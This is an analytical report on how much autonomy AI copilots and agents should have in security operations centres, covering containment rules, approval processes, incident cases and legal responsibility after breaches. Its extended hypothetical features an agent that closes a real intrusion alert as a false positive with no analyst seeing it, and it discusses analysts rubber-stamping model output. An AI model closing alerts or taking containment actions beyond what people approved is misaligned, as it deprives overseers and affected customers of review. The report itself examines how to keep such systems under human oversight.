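Participants disagreed about automatic containment. One analyst considered it too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chiefs among them thought the number of alerts made automation unavoidable. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage "impossible travel" alerts.

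*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar caution in 892 posts on Reddit's cybersecurity forums from December 2022 to September 2025. Of the 139 posts about triage and incident response, only five described systems that handled whole classes of task with little or no human involvement. One of the five came from a self-described security chief whose system isolated machines and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. Of 47 opinions about autonomy, 41 were negative, as were 55 of 58 about reliability.

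People are using the tools despite this caution. Among posts that revealed whether the writer had adopted them, 27% of those from November 2023 to September 2024 reported active use, compared with 58% of those from the next eleven months, although the first figure comes from only 26 posts. Of the posts about adopted uses, 28% concerned scripts and searches, 26% reports, and 18% triage and incident response.

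Both studies collected opinions and didn't measure performance. The interviewees were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who wrote the posts. Many of the opinions are also about models that newer ones have replaced. The studies are good evidence of what SOC staff are willing to delegate, but they can't show what a current system could do safely.

### The case for human control

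A manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. This was a nuisance while the model could only raise alerts, but if it had been allowed to contain threats, it could have cut off the backup server every night.

Connecting the model to more databases would solve only part of this problem. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes the six months two graduate students spent inside a company's SOC. The researchers point out that analysts share much of their unwritten knowledge in everyday conversation. For example, an analyst who is unsure about a backup can ask the person who runs it.

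Human control also matters because a centre can't always undo an action's effects, even when it can undo the action. Reconnecting a hospital server may take one click, but the hospital may already have cancelled operations. Timing matters too. If an intruder has access to three machines and the team has found only one, isolating it too early may warn the intruder to hide on the other two. The team may sensibly watch for a few hours and then cut off all three at once.

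Decisions that trade security against harm to the business should stay with someone who has the authority to make them. Suppose a factory could stop production overnight, at a known cost, to reduce the chance that an intruder sabotages it. The right choice depends partly on how much risk the company is willing to accept. The factory's manager may have the authority to decide that, but an analyst usually doesn't. A copilot wouldn't have that authority either, even if it could perfectly estimate the costs of a shutdown and of sabotage.

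But that manager can agree in writing beforehand that the centre may cut the factory's link to the office network if ransomware starts to spread there, so they don't have to be awake when the attack happens. The argument from authority therefore supports human control over the rules more strongly than human approval of every action.

### The case for letting systems act

Attackers can move faster than an approval process. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another, fell to an average of 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, adds that the average was 65% faster than the year before, and that one attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

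These figures cover intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells products that respond to attacks. We also can't tell from the average how many intruders would be faster than an analyst who answers in 15 minutes. But no analyst can read a request, check the evidence and approve it in 27 seconds.

People also miss attacks, and keeping a decision with them doesn't guarantee that they will make it in time. The unaided analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed about one malicious email in five. Albanese and colleagues describe a far more serious failure at the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. Russian intelligence got into its systems in July 2015. The FBI contacted the committee's IT contractor that September, but the contractor didn't discover unusual activity on the network until late April 2016.

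Many alerts currently get no human decision. IT-Online (2026) reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, in which organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources. An investigation took about 75 minutes on average, and 40% of respondents said their organisation had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because nobody could investigate the alerts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. Only 2% of organisations in that survey said they fully investigated every alert.

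Prophet Security and Dropzone AI both sell agents that investigate alerts, so a high figure helps their sales. The 28% and 55% figures may differ because the questions or respondents differed, and neither was measured from alert records. The surveys' adoption figures are closer, with 40% of Prophet Security's respondents using AI in daily SOC work and 39% of Dropzone AI's using it in full production.

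When nobody would otherwise read an alert, a copilot should be compared with no review. Suppose the example centre, which gets 10 attack alerts among 10,000 a day, leaves a random 28% unread. On average, these would include about three attack alerts. The copilot from the same example would catch two or three of them, along with about 140 false positives. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because centres tend to skip the alerts they consider least important.

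The centre should record these alerts as closed by the copilot without human review. If analysts discover an incident a month later, they can search the copilot's closures first.

### Who should decide what

How easily a centre can reverse a decision depends partly on whether anyone will notice a mistake. Isolating a laptop is often safer to automate than closing an alert, although it sounds more drastic. The owner of a healthy laptop will probably phone within minutes if the centre isolates it, but nobody complains when the centre closes an alert about a real intruder.

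The table sorts six common decisions by how easily the centre can reverse them, how much harm a mistake would do, and how long they can wait.

| Decision | Who decides | On what evidence | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to an alert | The copilot | Records that it cites | The alert stays in the queue |
| Close an alert | The copilot for low-harm types that people have approved; otherwise an analyst | A confirmed innocent explanation | The alert stays open and moves up the queue |
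| Isolate a laptop | A fixed rule if the evidence is strong; otherwise an analyst | Harmful behaviour on that laptop | Isolate it after 15 minutes |
| Disable an administrator | A senior analyst on call | The account's recent actions and a phone call to its owner | End its sessions and require a new sign-in |
| Stop a production system | The manager responsible for it | Signs that the attack threatens the system, and the cost and safety of stopping | Take a smaller step that the manager approved in advance |
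| Declare an incident | A named incident manager, with legal advice | What is known about the affected systems and data | The next person on the list decides, while containment continues |

A cost comparison like the earlier one for dismissing alerts shows why the laptop and the production system need different treatment. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, C the cost of containing a healthy system, and W the extra harm from waiting for a person if the attack is real. Assume that a real attack would require containment anyway, and that the person would make the right decision. Acting immediately is then better on average if

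p > C / (C + W)

Suppose, for illustration, that isolating a healthy laptop costs $300 in lost work, and waiting during a real attack adds an average of $30,000 in damage. Immediate isolation is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If stopping a factory costs $1 million and waiting during an attack would add the same amount in damage, the chance has to be above 50%. A copilot's stated confidence is a poor estimate of that chance unless the centre has checked its calibration. A rule for isolating laptops should therefore depend on specific behaviour, such as a program encrypting hundreds of files.

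When the evidence against a laptop is weaker, 15 minutes gives an analyst time to review it and is only about half of CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The centre should exempt laptops that control machinery or that its incident responders need, and the hourly cap on isolations should apply to this rule too.

Deciding whether to lock an administrator's account is harder because a mistake either way is serious. An intruder who controls the account may be able to switch off security software everywhere. But if the centre locks out the real administrator during an attack, it may lose the person best able to stop the attack. Ending the account's sessions and asking for a new sign-in is a useful compromise, since it delays a real administrator by only a minute or two.

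The intruder at FireEye had registered a second phone and so could have passed this new check. The centre should accept only a phone or security key that the administrator registered before the suspicious activity began. The analyst should also call the number in the staff directory rather than the one in the account's profile, which an intruder may have changed.

Stopping a production system abruptly can damage equipment or endanger people, so the manager needs advice from the engineers who run it as well as from the SOC. In an emergency, a smaller step might be to block remote access while the machines keep running. The manager and engineers should check beforehand that the system works safely without it.

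Declaring an incident is mainly a decision about the organisation's response. At the company Hahn and colleagues studied, the legal team said that after a serious loss or alteration of data, staff from several teams have to work out the causes within a strict time limit. A declaration can also trigger reporting deadlines. A copilot can assemble the facts and draft the announcement, but a company can't easily take back a warning to its customers. Containment shouldn't wait for the declaration, because an intruder will carry on in the meantime.

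### When waiting was costly

On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for clients, accidentally downloaded a malicious file. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that the company's systems raised a high-priority alert within 10 minutes and took some automated action. Capita did not quarantine the device for 58 hours. Slaughter and May's *Preventing core technical failures* gives the company's target response time as one hour.

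According to Alston & Bird, the attackers had access to a domain administrator account within four hours of the download. Such an account can control most of a company's Windows network. RPC's *Capita fined £14m after cyber attack triggered by compromised employee device* reports that the attackers took almost a terabyte of data and then deployed ransomware, and that Capita did not fully restore its systems until mid-June. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reports that the attackers stole the data of 6,656,037 people.

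Under the rule in the table, the centre would have isolated the device 15 minutes after the alert, at most 25 minutes after the download. If the alert had been false, one employee would have temporarily lost the use of a computer.

Isolating the first device would have cut the attacker's time on it from more than two days to less than half an hour. This might not have ended the attack, because the attacker could already have reached another machine. The ICO also found that Capita had not taken adequate steps to stop intruders from moving through its network and gaining higher privileges.

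A human analyst who met Capita's one-hour response target would probably also have isolated the device before the attacker got the administrator account, although the published timeline doesn't rule out an earlier takeover. Capita knew its SOC was short of staff, and the company had consistently missed its response targets since at least September 2022. A centre with that record should plan as if no analyst will respond to an alert.

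### When automatic containment caused the outage

In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, which checks employees' sign-ins, locked legitimate users out at many organisations. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) reports that the accounts locked automatically after alerts that the users' credentials had been found on the dark web or elsewhere. Administrators doubted the alerts because the passwords were used only for those accounts.

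Many administrators blamed a new Microsoft feature called MACE Credential Revocation, which was meant to detect leaked credentials. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Microsoft traced the problem to its own logging. According to SOCRadar, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, the data that keeps people signed in, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. The tokens then became invalid, which set off the false alerts and the lockouts.

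Microsoft said this affected a small percentage of users between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on 20 April. That doesn't fit the reports of lockouts from the evening of 18 April, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* notes that the company gave users different explanations.

In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator describes finding their own account blocked on a Saturday morning. They suspected a false positive and considered leaked passwords a small risk for accounts with strong multi-factor authentication, but thought it unwise to take chances with passwords. The easiest way to unblock the account was to change its password.

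The reports attribute the lockouts to ordinary automation, not to a language model, but an agent with permission to disable accounts could have acted on the same false alerts. Wrongly locking one account may be harmless if an administrator can reverse it the next day, but a faulty signal can lock many accounts at once, including the administrator's.

An analyst looking at these alerts together might have found it strange that several people with unique passwords had apparently lost them at the same time. A centre can write part of that judgement into its rules. It could require a second, independent sign of a break-in, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, before locking an account. It could also pause automatic lockouts and call an analyst after the fifth lockout in an hour.

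The drawback of these limits is that an attacker who really has stolen hundreds of passwords would trigger the same pause. Requiring new sign-ins while the analyst investigates would reduce that risk. The centre should also keep an emergency administrator account that the automation can't lock, with its credentials stored offline and an alert on every use.

### What makes approval more than a formality

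A person can approve every action and still have little influence over what happens. One manager told Thurner and colleagues how this could begin: the tool works well for a while, and then "they skip the review, because it's easier". Participants also thought that tired or hurried analysts were more likely to accept a model's output, and that people felt less responsible when a model contributed to a decision. A few admitted that they didn't always check the output.

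An approver first needs enough time. If a system sends an analyst 120 requests in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has four minutes for each, without a break. That may be enough to approve isolating a laptop that is encrypting its own files, but not to work out whether an administrator's unusual commands are part of planned maintenance. Letting a rule handle the clear laptop cases would leave the analyst more time to check administrators' commands.

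The approver needs the original alert, the cited records, access to the SIEM, contact details for the people involved, and information about what the action would interrupt. For example, an approver asked to disable an account called `svc-batch2` needs to know that it runs the payroll tonight, because the request may otherwise look harmless.

Most importantly, the approver must be free to refuse. An analyst judged on response speed has a reason to approve requests quickly. An analyst at an outside firm may feel unable to overrule a policy the client has bought. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the system should offer alternatives, such as blocking one internet address or watching the account for another ten minutes.

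A centre can test whether analysts are checking requests by occasionally adding one that is clearly wrong to anyone who looks at the records, and making sure that approving it has no real effect. Counting refusals isn't enough, because an analyst who approves 200 requests in a row may have stopped looking, or all 200 may have been correct.

The rarest decisions need rehearsal as well. At the company Hahn and colleagues studied, analysts had difficulty walking the researchers through a root-cause investigation, partly because serious incidents were so uncommon and partly because the data was sensitive. A manager who has never considered stopping a factory may also struggle to decide at three in the morning. The centre could phone that manager unannounced during an exercise, present incomplete evidence, and time the decision.

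## Who answers for a wrong decision made with a copilot?

When a copilot's mistake leads to a data breach, regulators and customers will usually hold the organisation that used it responsible, because the law puts security duties on organisations and their managers. Inside the organisation, whoever let the copilot make that kind of decision should bear most of the responsibility. An analyst should share it only if they had a realistic chance of catching the mistake. This split is a judgement about fairness, since no court or regulator seems to have ruled on a breach that a SOC copilot missed.

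Suppose the accountant from the earlier example works for an electricity supplier in the EU, and the shares of its American parent company trade in New York. At 3 a.m. on Monday 2 March, an intruder signs in to her account. An agent looks for other activity from the same address, finds none, and six minutes later closes the alert as a false positive. No analyst sees it. Over the next 18 days, the intruder copies the names, addresses and bank details of 40,000 customers, and criminals use them to send convincing fake bills. On Friday 20 March, a customer complains after paying one of these bills. An analyst traces the stolen details to the accountant's mailbox, and by 10 a.m. the team is confident that a serious breach has happened.

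### What the board answers for

The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022) sets security duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Each member state writes these duties into its own law, so the details vary by country. Article 20 requires an organisation's "management body", usually its board, to approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of this body must also take training. National law must allow the body to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on security measures. The board can therefore let the head of security run the copilot, but it must still oversee the result.

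One missed attack doesn't prove that the supplier broke those rules. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which depend on the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and severe incidents are. It also requires procedures for assessing whether the measures work. A board would have a reasonable defence if it had asked how often the agent missed staged attacks and had limited what the agent could close, but a much weaker one if it had allowed an untested agent to close sign-in alerts.

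NIS2 calls the most critical organisations "essential" and the others it covers "important". For an essential organisation, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of the whole group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an important one, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. If the electricity group's turnover is €2 billion, the supplier could face a fine of €40 million. If a data protection authority fines the supplier for the same conduct, the NIS2 authority can't also fine it.

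The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that NIS2 also makes managers personally accountable. The most severe sanction temporarily bans a chief executive from holding a management role. The authority can seek this ban only if an essential organisation has not complied with earlier orders and has then missed a further deadline, and the ban ends once the organisation complies. One wrongly closed alert wouldn't lead to a ban, but ignoring an order to fix or restrict the agent could.

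### When do the reporting deadlines start?

NIS2 requires organisations to report "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The fake bills would probably meet that test.

The deadlines run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission (2024) explains when that is in a regulation for digital businesses, including firms that run SOCs for others. An organisation should assess a suspicious event promptly, and becomes aware once that assessment makes it reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The regulation doesn't cover electricity suppliers, but their regulators may well interpret awareness in the same way. On that reading, the supplier became aware at 10 a.m. on 20 March. A regulator could still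 ask whether the agent's six-minute investigation on 2 March was an adequate assessment.

The American parent has a separate duty to investors under a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a public company must disclose an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company can't put off that decision indefinitely, because the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. If the parent decides on Wednesday 25 March that the breach is material, the group faces these deadlines:

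| Deadline | What the group must submit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March, 10 a.m. | An early warning, stating whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries | NIS2, 24 hours |
| Monday 23 March, 10 a.m. | An initial assessment of severity and impact | NIS2, 72 hours |
| Monday 23 March, 10 a.m. | A report to the data protection authority | EU data protection law, 72 hours |
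| Tuesday 31 March | Form 8-K, describing the incident and its likely effect on the company | SEC, four business days |
| Thursday 23 April | A final report, including the likely cause and the remedies | NIS2, one month after the 72-hour notification |

The US Attorney General can delay the SEC disclosure if disclosing would create a serious risk, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Form 8-K*. Foreign companies listed in the US use a different form. If the first disclosure is missing important facts, the company must file an amendment within four business days of establishing them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*.

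The timing would be less clear if the agent had correctly flagged the sign-in as malicious at 3:06 a.m. but nobody had read the result until nine. NIS2 doesn't specify whether a company is aware of something that only its software has detected. The cautious approach is to count the reporting deadline from when the agent produced its result, if that result already described a significant incident, although a single sign-in would rarely be enough.

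A copilot could help the team meet these deadlines by drafting the reports, but someone has to check them for factual errors, which were common in the summaries Google tested. NIS2 treats "false or grossly inaccurate information" about an incident as a serious infringement. Reporting promptly does not in itself increase the company's liability.

### Is a SOC copilot high-risk under the EU AI Act?

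A copilot used only for cybersecurity is probably not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act (2024). The Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Recital 55 gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, but excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals help interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

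The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An agent that sorts sign-in alerts for an electricity supplier doesn't obviously have that purpose.

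However, the amended definition, published in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. An agent that can disconnect a power station's control equipment might create such a danger by mistake. Recital 55 suggests that this agent would still be exempt if its only purpose was cybersecurity, but this is less certain than for an agent that can only close alerts. The supplier should take legal advice before giving an agent control over industrial equipment.

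According to the European Commission, AI built into a physical product comes under a separate test. It is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to count as high-risk. That document interpreted the Act before the 2026 amendment and concerned components inside devices, not software that a SOC uses to sort alerts. A vendor that builds an attack detector into a hospital monitor should still check whether the detector counts as high-risk.

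The Act's human oversight duties apply to a SOC copilot only if it is high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 regulation postponed these duties until at least December 2027. A lighter duty applies to all copilots, high-risk or not. The supplier must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", which could include training analysts to question "harmless" verdicts.

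The AI Act therefore probably didn't require anyone to review the accountant's alert before the agent closed it. The supplier's duty to control that risk comes mainly from NIS2 and data protection law.

### Two cases against security chiefs

Heads of security sometimes worry that they will be personally prosecuted after a breach. Much of that fear comes from two American cases, neither of which involved AI or a wrongly closed alert.

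In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that a court threw out most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow set of fraud claims about the company's security disclosures go ahead. On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as discretionary and states that it doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases, so it doesn't rule out action against other security chiefs.

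By contrast, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of two felonies in October 2022 for hiding a data breach. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, he learned in November 2016 that hackers had stolen records of about 57 million users and drivers, ten days after he testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in its investigation of an earlier breach at Uber. He hid the new breach from the FTC and Uber's own lawyers, and arranged to pay the hackers to sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

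The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that Sullivan lost his appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), which leaves his conviction in place.

Both cases depended on what security chiefs told others or kept from them. They are therefore more relevant to the electricity group's public statements than to the wrongly closed alert. The SEC requires companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. If the parent had told investors that analysts investigate every alert while an agent was closing most of them without an analyst seeing them, that statement could cause legal trouble even if the agent performed well. The head of security would also face far more risk by hiding the agent's mistake than by reporting it.

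### What the outside provider and the vendor answer for

If the supplier had hired an outside firm to run its SOC and that firm had turned on the agent, NIS2 would still require the supplier to manage its own risks, including those from its service providers. Leehealey, who works for the AI vendor Strike48, quotes Keven Knight, head of the security firm Talion, as saying that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred". That is broadly true of the supplier's legal duties, but a contract can determine who bears much of the cost.

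The outside firm has its own duties, which concern the security of its own systems and services. The European Commission's *Article 10 Significant incidents with regard to managed service providers* (2024) covers companies that carry out or assist with other organisations' cybersecurity risk management, which includes most outside SOCs. The firm's responsibility to the supplier for a wrongly closed alert depends mainly on their contract, which should therefore list the types of alert that the agent may close and require the supplier's consent before the firm adds to them. The contract should also set a deadline, such as one hour, for telling the supplier about a suspected missed attack, because customers would go on receiving fake bills without a warning during any delay.

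The vendor should answer for the accuracy of its claims, for flaws it knew about, and for telling customers about changes to the model. It can't fairly answer for a wrong closure if the customer turned on automatic closure against its advice. Vendors rarely promise to catch every attack, and an advertised rate of agreement with analysts isn't such a promise. Software contracts also commonly limit what the vendor has to pay. If the copilot costs €200,000 a year, the contract limits liability to one year's fees, and a breach costs the customer €5 million, the customer could recover at most 4% of its loss from the vendor.

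Customers who lost money would normally claim from the supplier. EU data protection law lets people claim compensation for harm from an infringement, and a company that controls their data escapes liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which applies from 9 December 2026, lets people claim directly from the makers of defective software. But it covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, so it would probably not help someone whose bank details were copied.

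Insurance may cover part of the cost, but only if the company described its security accurately. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy, saying that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells its insurer that analysts review all alerts could have a similar dispute after letting an AI agent close them, although the Travelers case did not involve AI. Few contract terms or insurance conditions specific to SOC agents seem to be public, so a buyer should ask in writing what they are and whether the policy excludes losses from AI.

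### When the blame falls on the analyst

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

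One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the control room's design made those mistakes more likely. A copilot's report of "no related activity" can be similarly misleading if it means only that a narrow search found nothing.

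Suppose a tier 1 analyst had approved the agent's recommendation to close the accountant's alert. The company could then name her as the person who made the decision, but her approval would have been close to a formality if the screen showed only the agent's summary and 30 more requests were waiting. Replacing her is unlikely to prevent the next mistake, because professional analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial also often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts.

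It is fair to hold the analyst responsible only if she had the authority to reject the copilot's recommendation, enough time to check it, and access to the information that would have revealed the mistake. If she had all three and skipped a check that the runbook required, she should answer for that. Otherwise, the people who designed the process should answer for the wrong decision.

| Who | What they should answer for in this case | What they shouldn't be blamed for |
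|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Checks that she had the time, authority and information to make | An alert that the agent closed without showing her |
| Head of security | Letting the agent close sign-in alerts, and testing how many attacks it missed | A rare miss after sound testing and honest reporting |
| Board | Approving the policy, paying for enough staff and acting on warnings | The details of individual alerts |
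| Outside SOC firm | Following the agreed limits and reporting suspected misses quickly | Settings that the supplier insisted on after a clear warning |
| Vendor | Accurate claims, known flaws and notice of changes | Uses that it clearly advised against |

Investigators should ask what the head of security knew when she approved the policy. A bad outcome doesn't prove that she made a bad decision, because any policy that closes alerts will sometimes close a real one, and so will human analysts. Her decision may have been reasonable if the agent had caught 100 varied sign-in attacks in testing, but it would be much harder to defend if she had relied on the agent agreeing with analysts for a week.

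When five parties share responsibility, each may blame the others, or all may blame the model. The centre can reduce this risk by naming one owner for each type of alert that an agent may close. The owner needs the power to switch off automatic closure and the time to review how well it is working. Without these, the owner would take the blame for mistakes they had little control over.

### Records needed to reconstruct the decision

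Nobody can apply these tests fairly without a record of what the agent did. For the accountant's alert, a useful record would contain the following:

| Record | Example | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and time | Sign-in from a new country at 03:00, closed at 03:06 | To set the closure against the intruder's actions |
| Model and instructions | The exact version of each, and the date of the last change | To check whether an update caused the error |
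| Searches | Activity from the same address in the past hour | To find the searches that the agent should have run |
| Evidence returned | No matching records, and no failed searches | To tell an empty result from a broken connection |
| Verdict | "False positive", with its confidence and stated reasons | To compare the conclusion with the evidence |
| Approver | No analyst; automatic closure under a policy that the head of security approved on 12 January | To identify who had authority over the decision |

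If a person approved the closure, the record should also include what was on their screen and how long they had it open. The centre should save the evidence as well as the search terms, because logs expire and the same search may later return different results. Running the model again isn't a reliable substitute, because the vendor may have retired that version and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model's written reasons may not reflect what led to its verdict, so the list of searches is usually better evidence.

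The centre needs to keep these records for longer than an intruder might stay hidden. In this case, 30 days would have been enough, but at the Democratic National Committee about nine months passed between the break-in and the discovery of unusual activity.

Companies may hesitate to keep detailed records of their own mistakes. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's case would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. The fear is understandable, since if the agent failed a test in January and nobody acted on it, a record of the failure would hurt the supplier. But NIS2 lets regulators demand evidence that security policies work in practice, and the final report must describe the incident in detail. A supplier without records would struggle to meet either requirement, and an analyst who had questioned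 the agent's verdict could not prove it.
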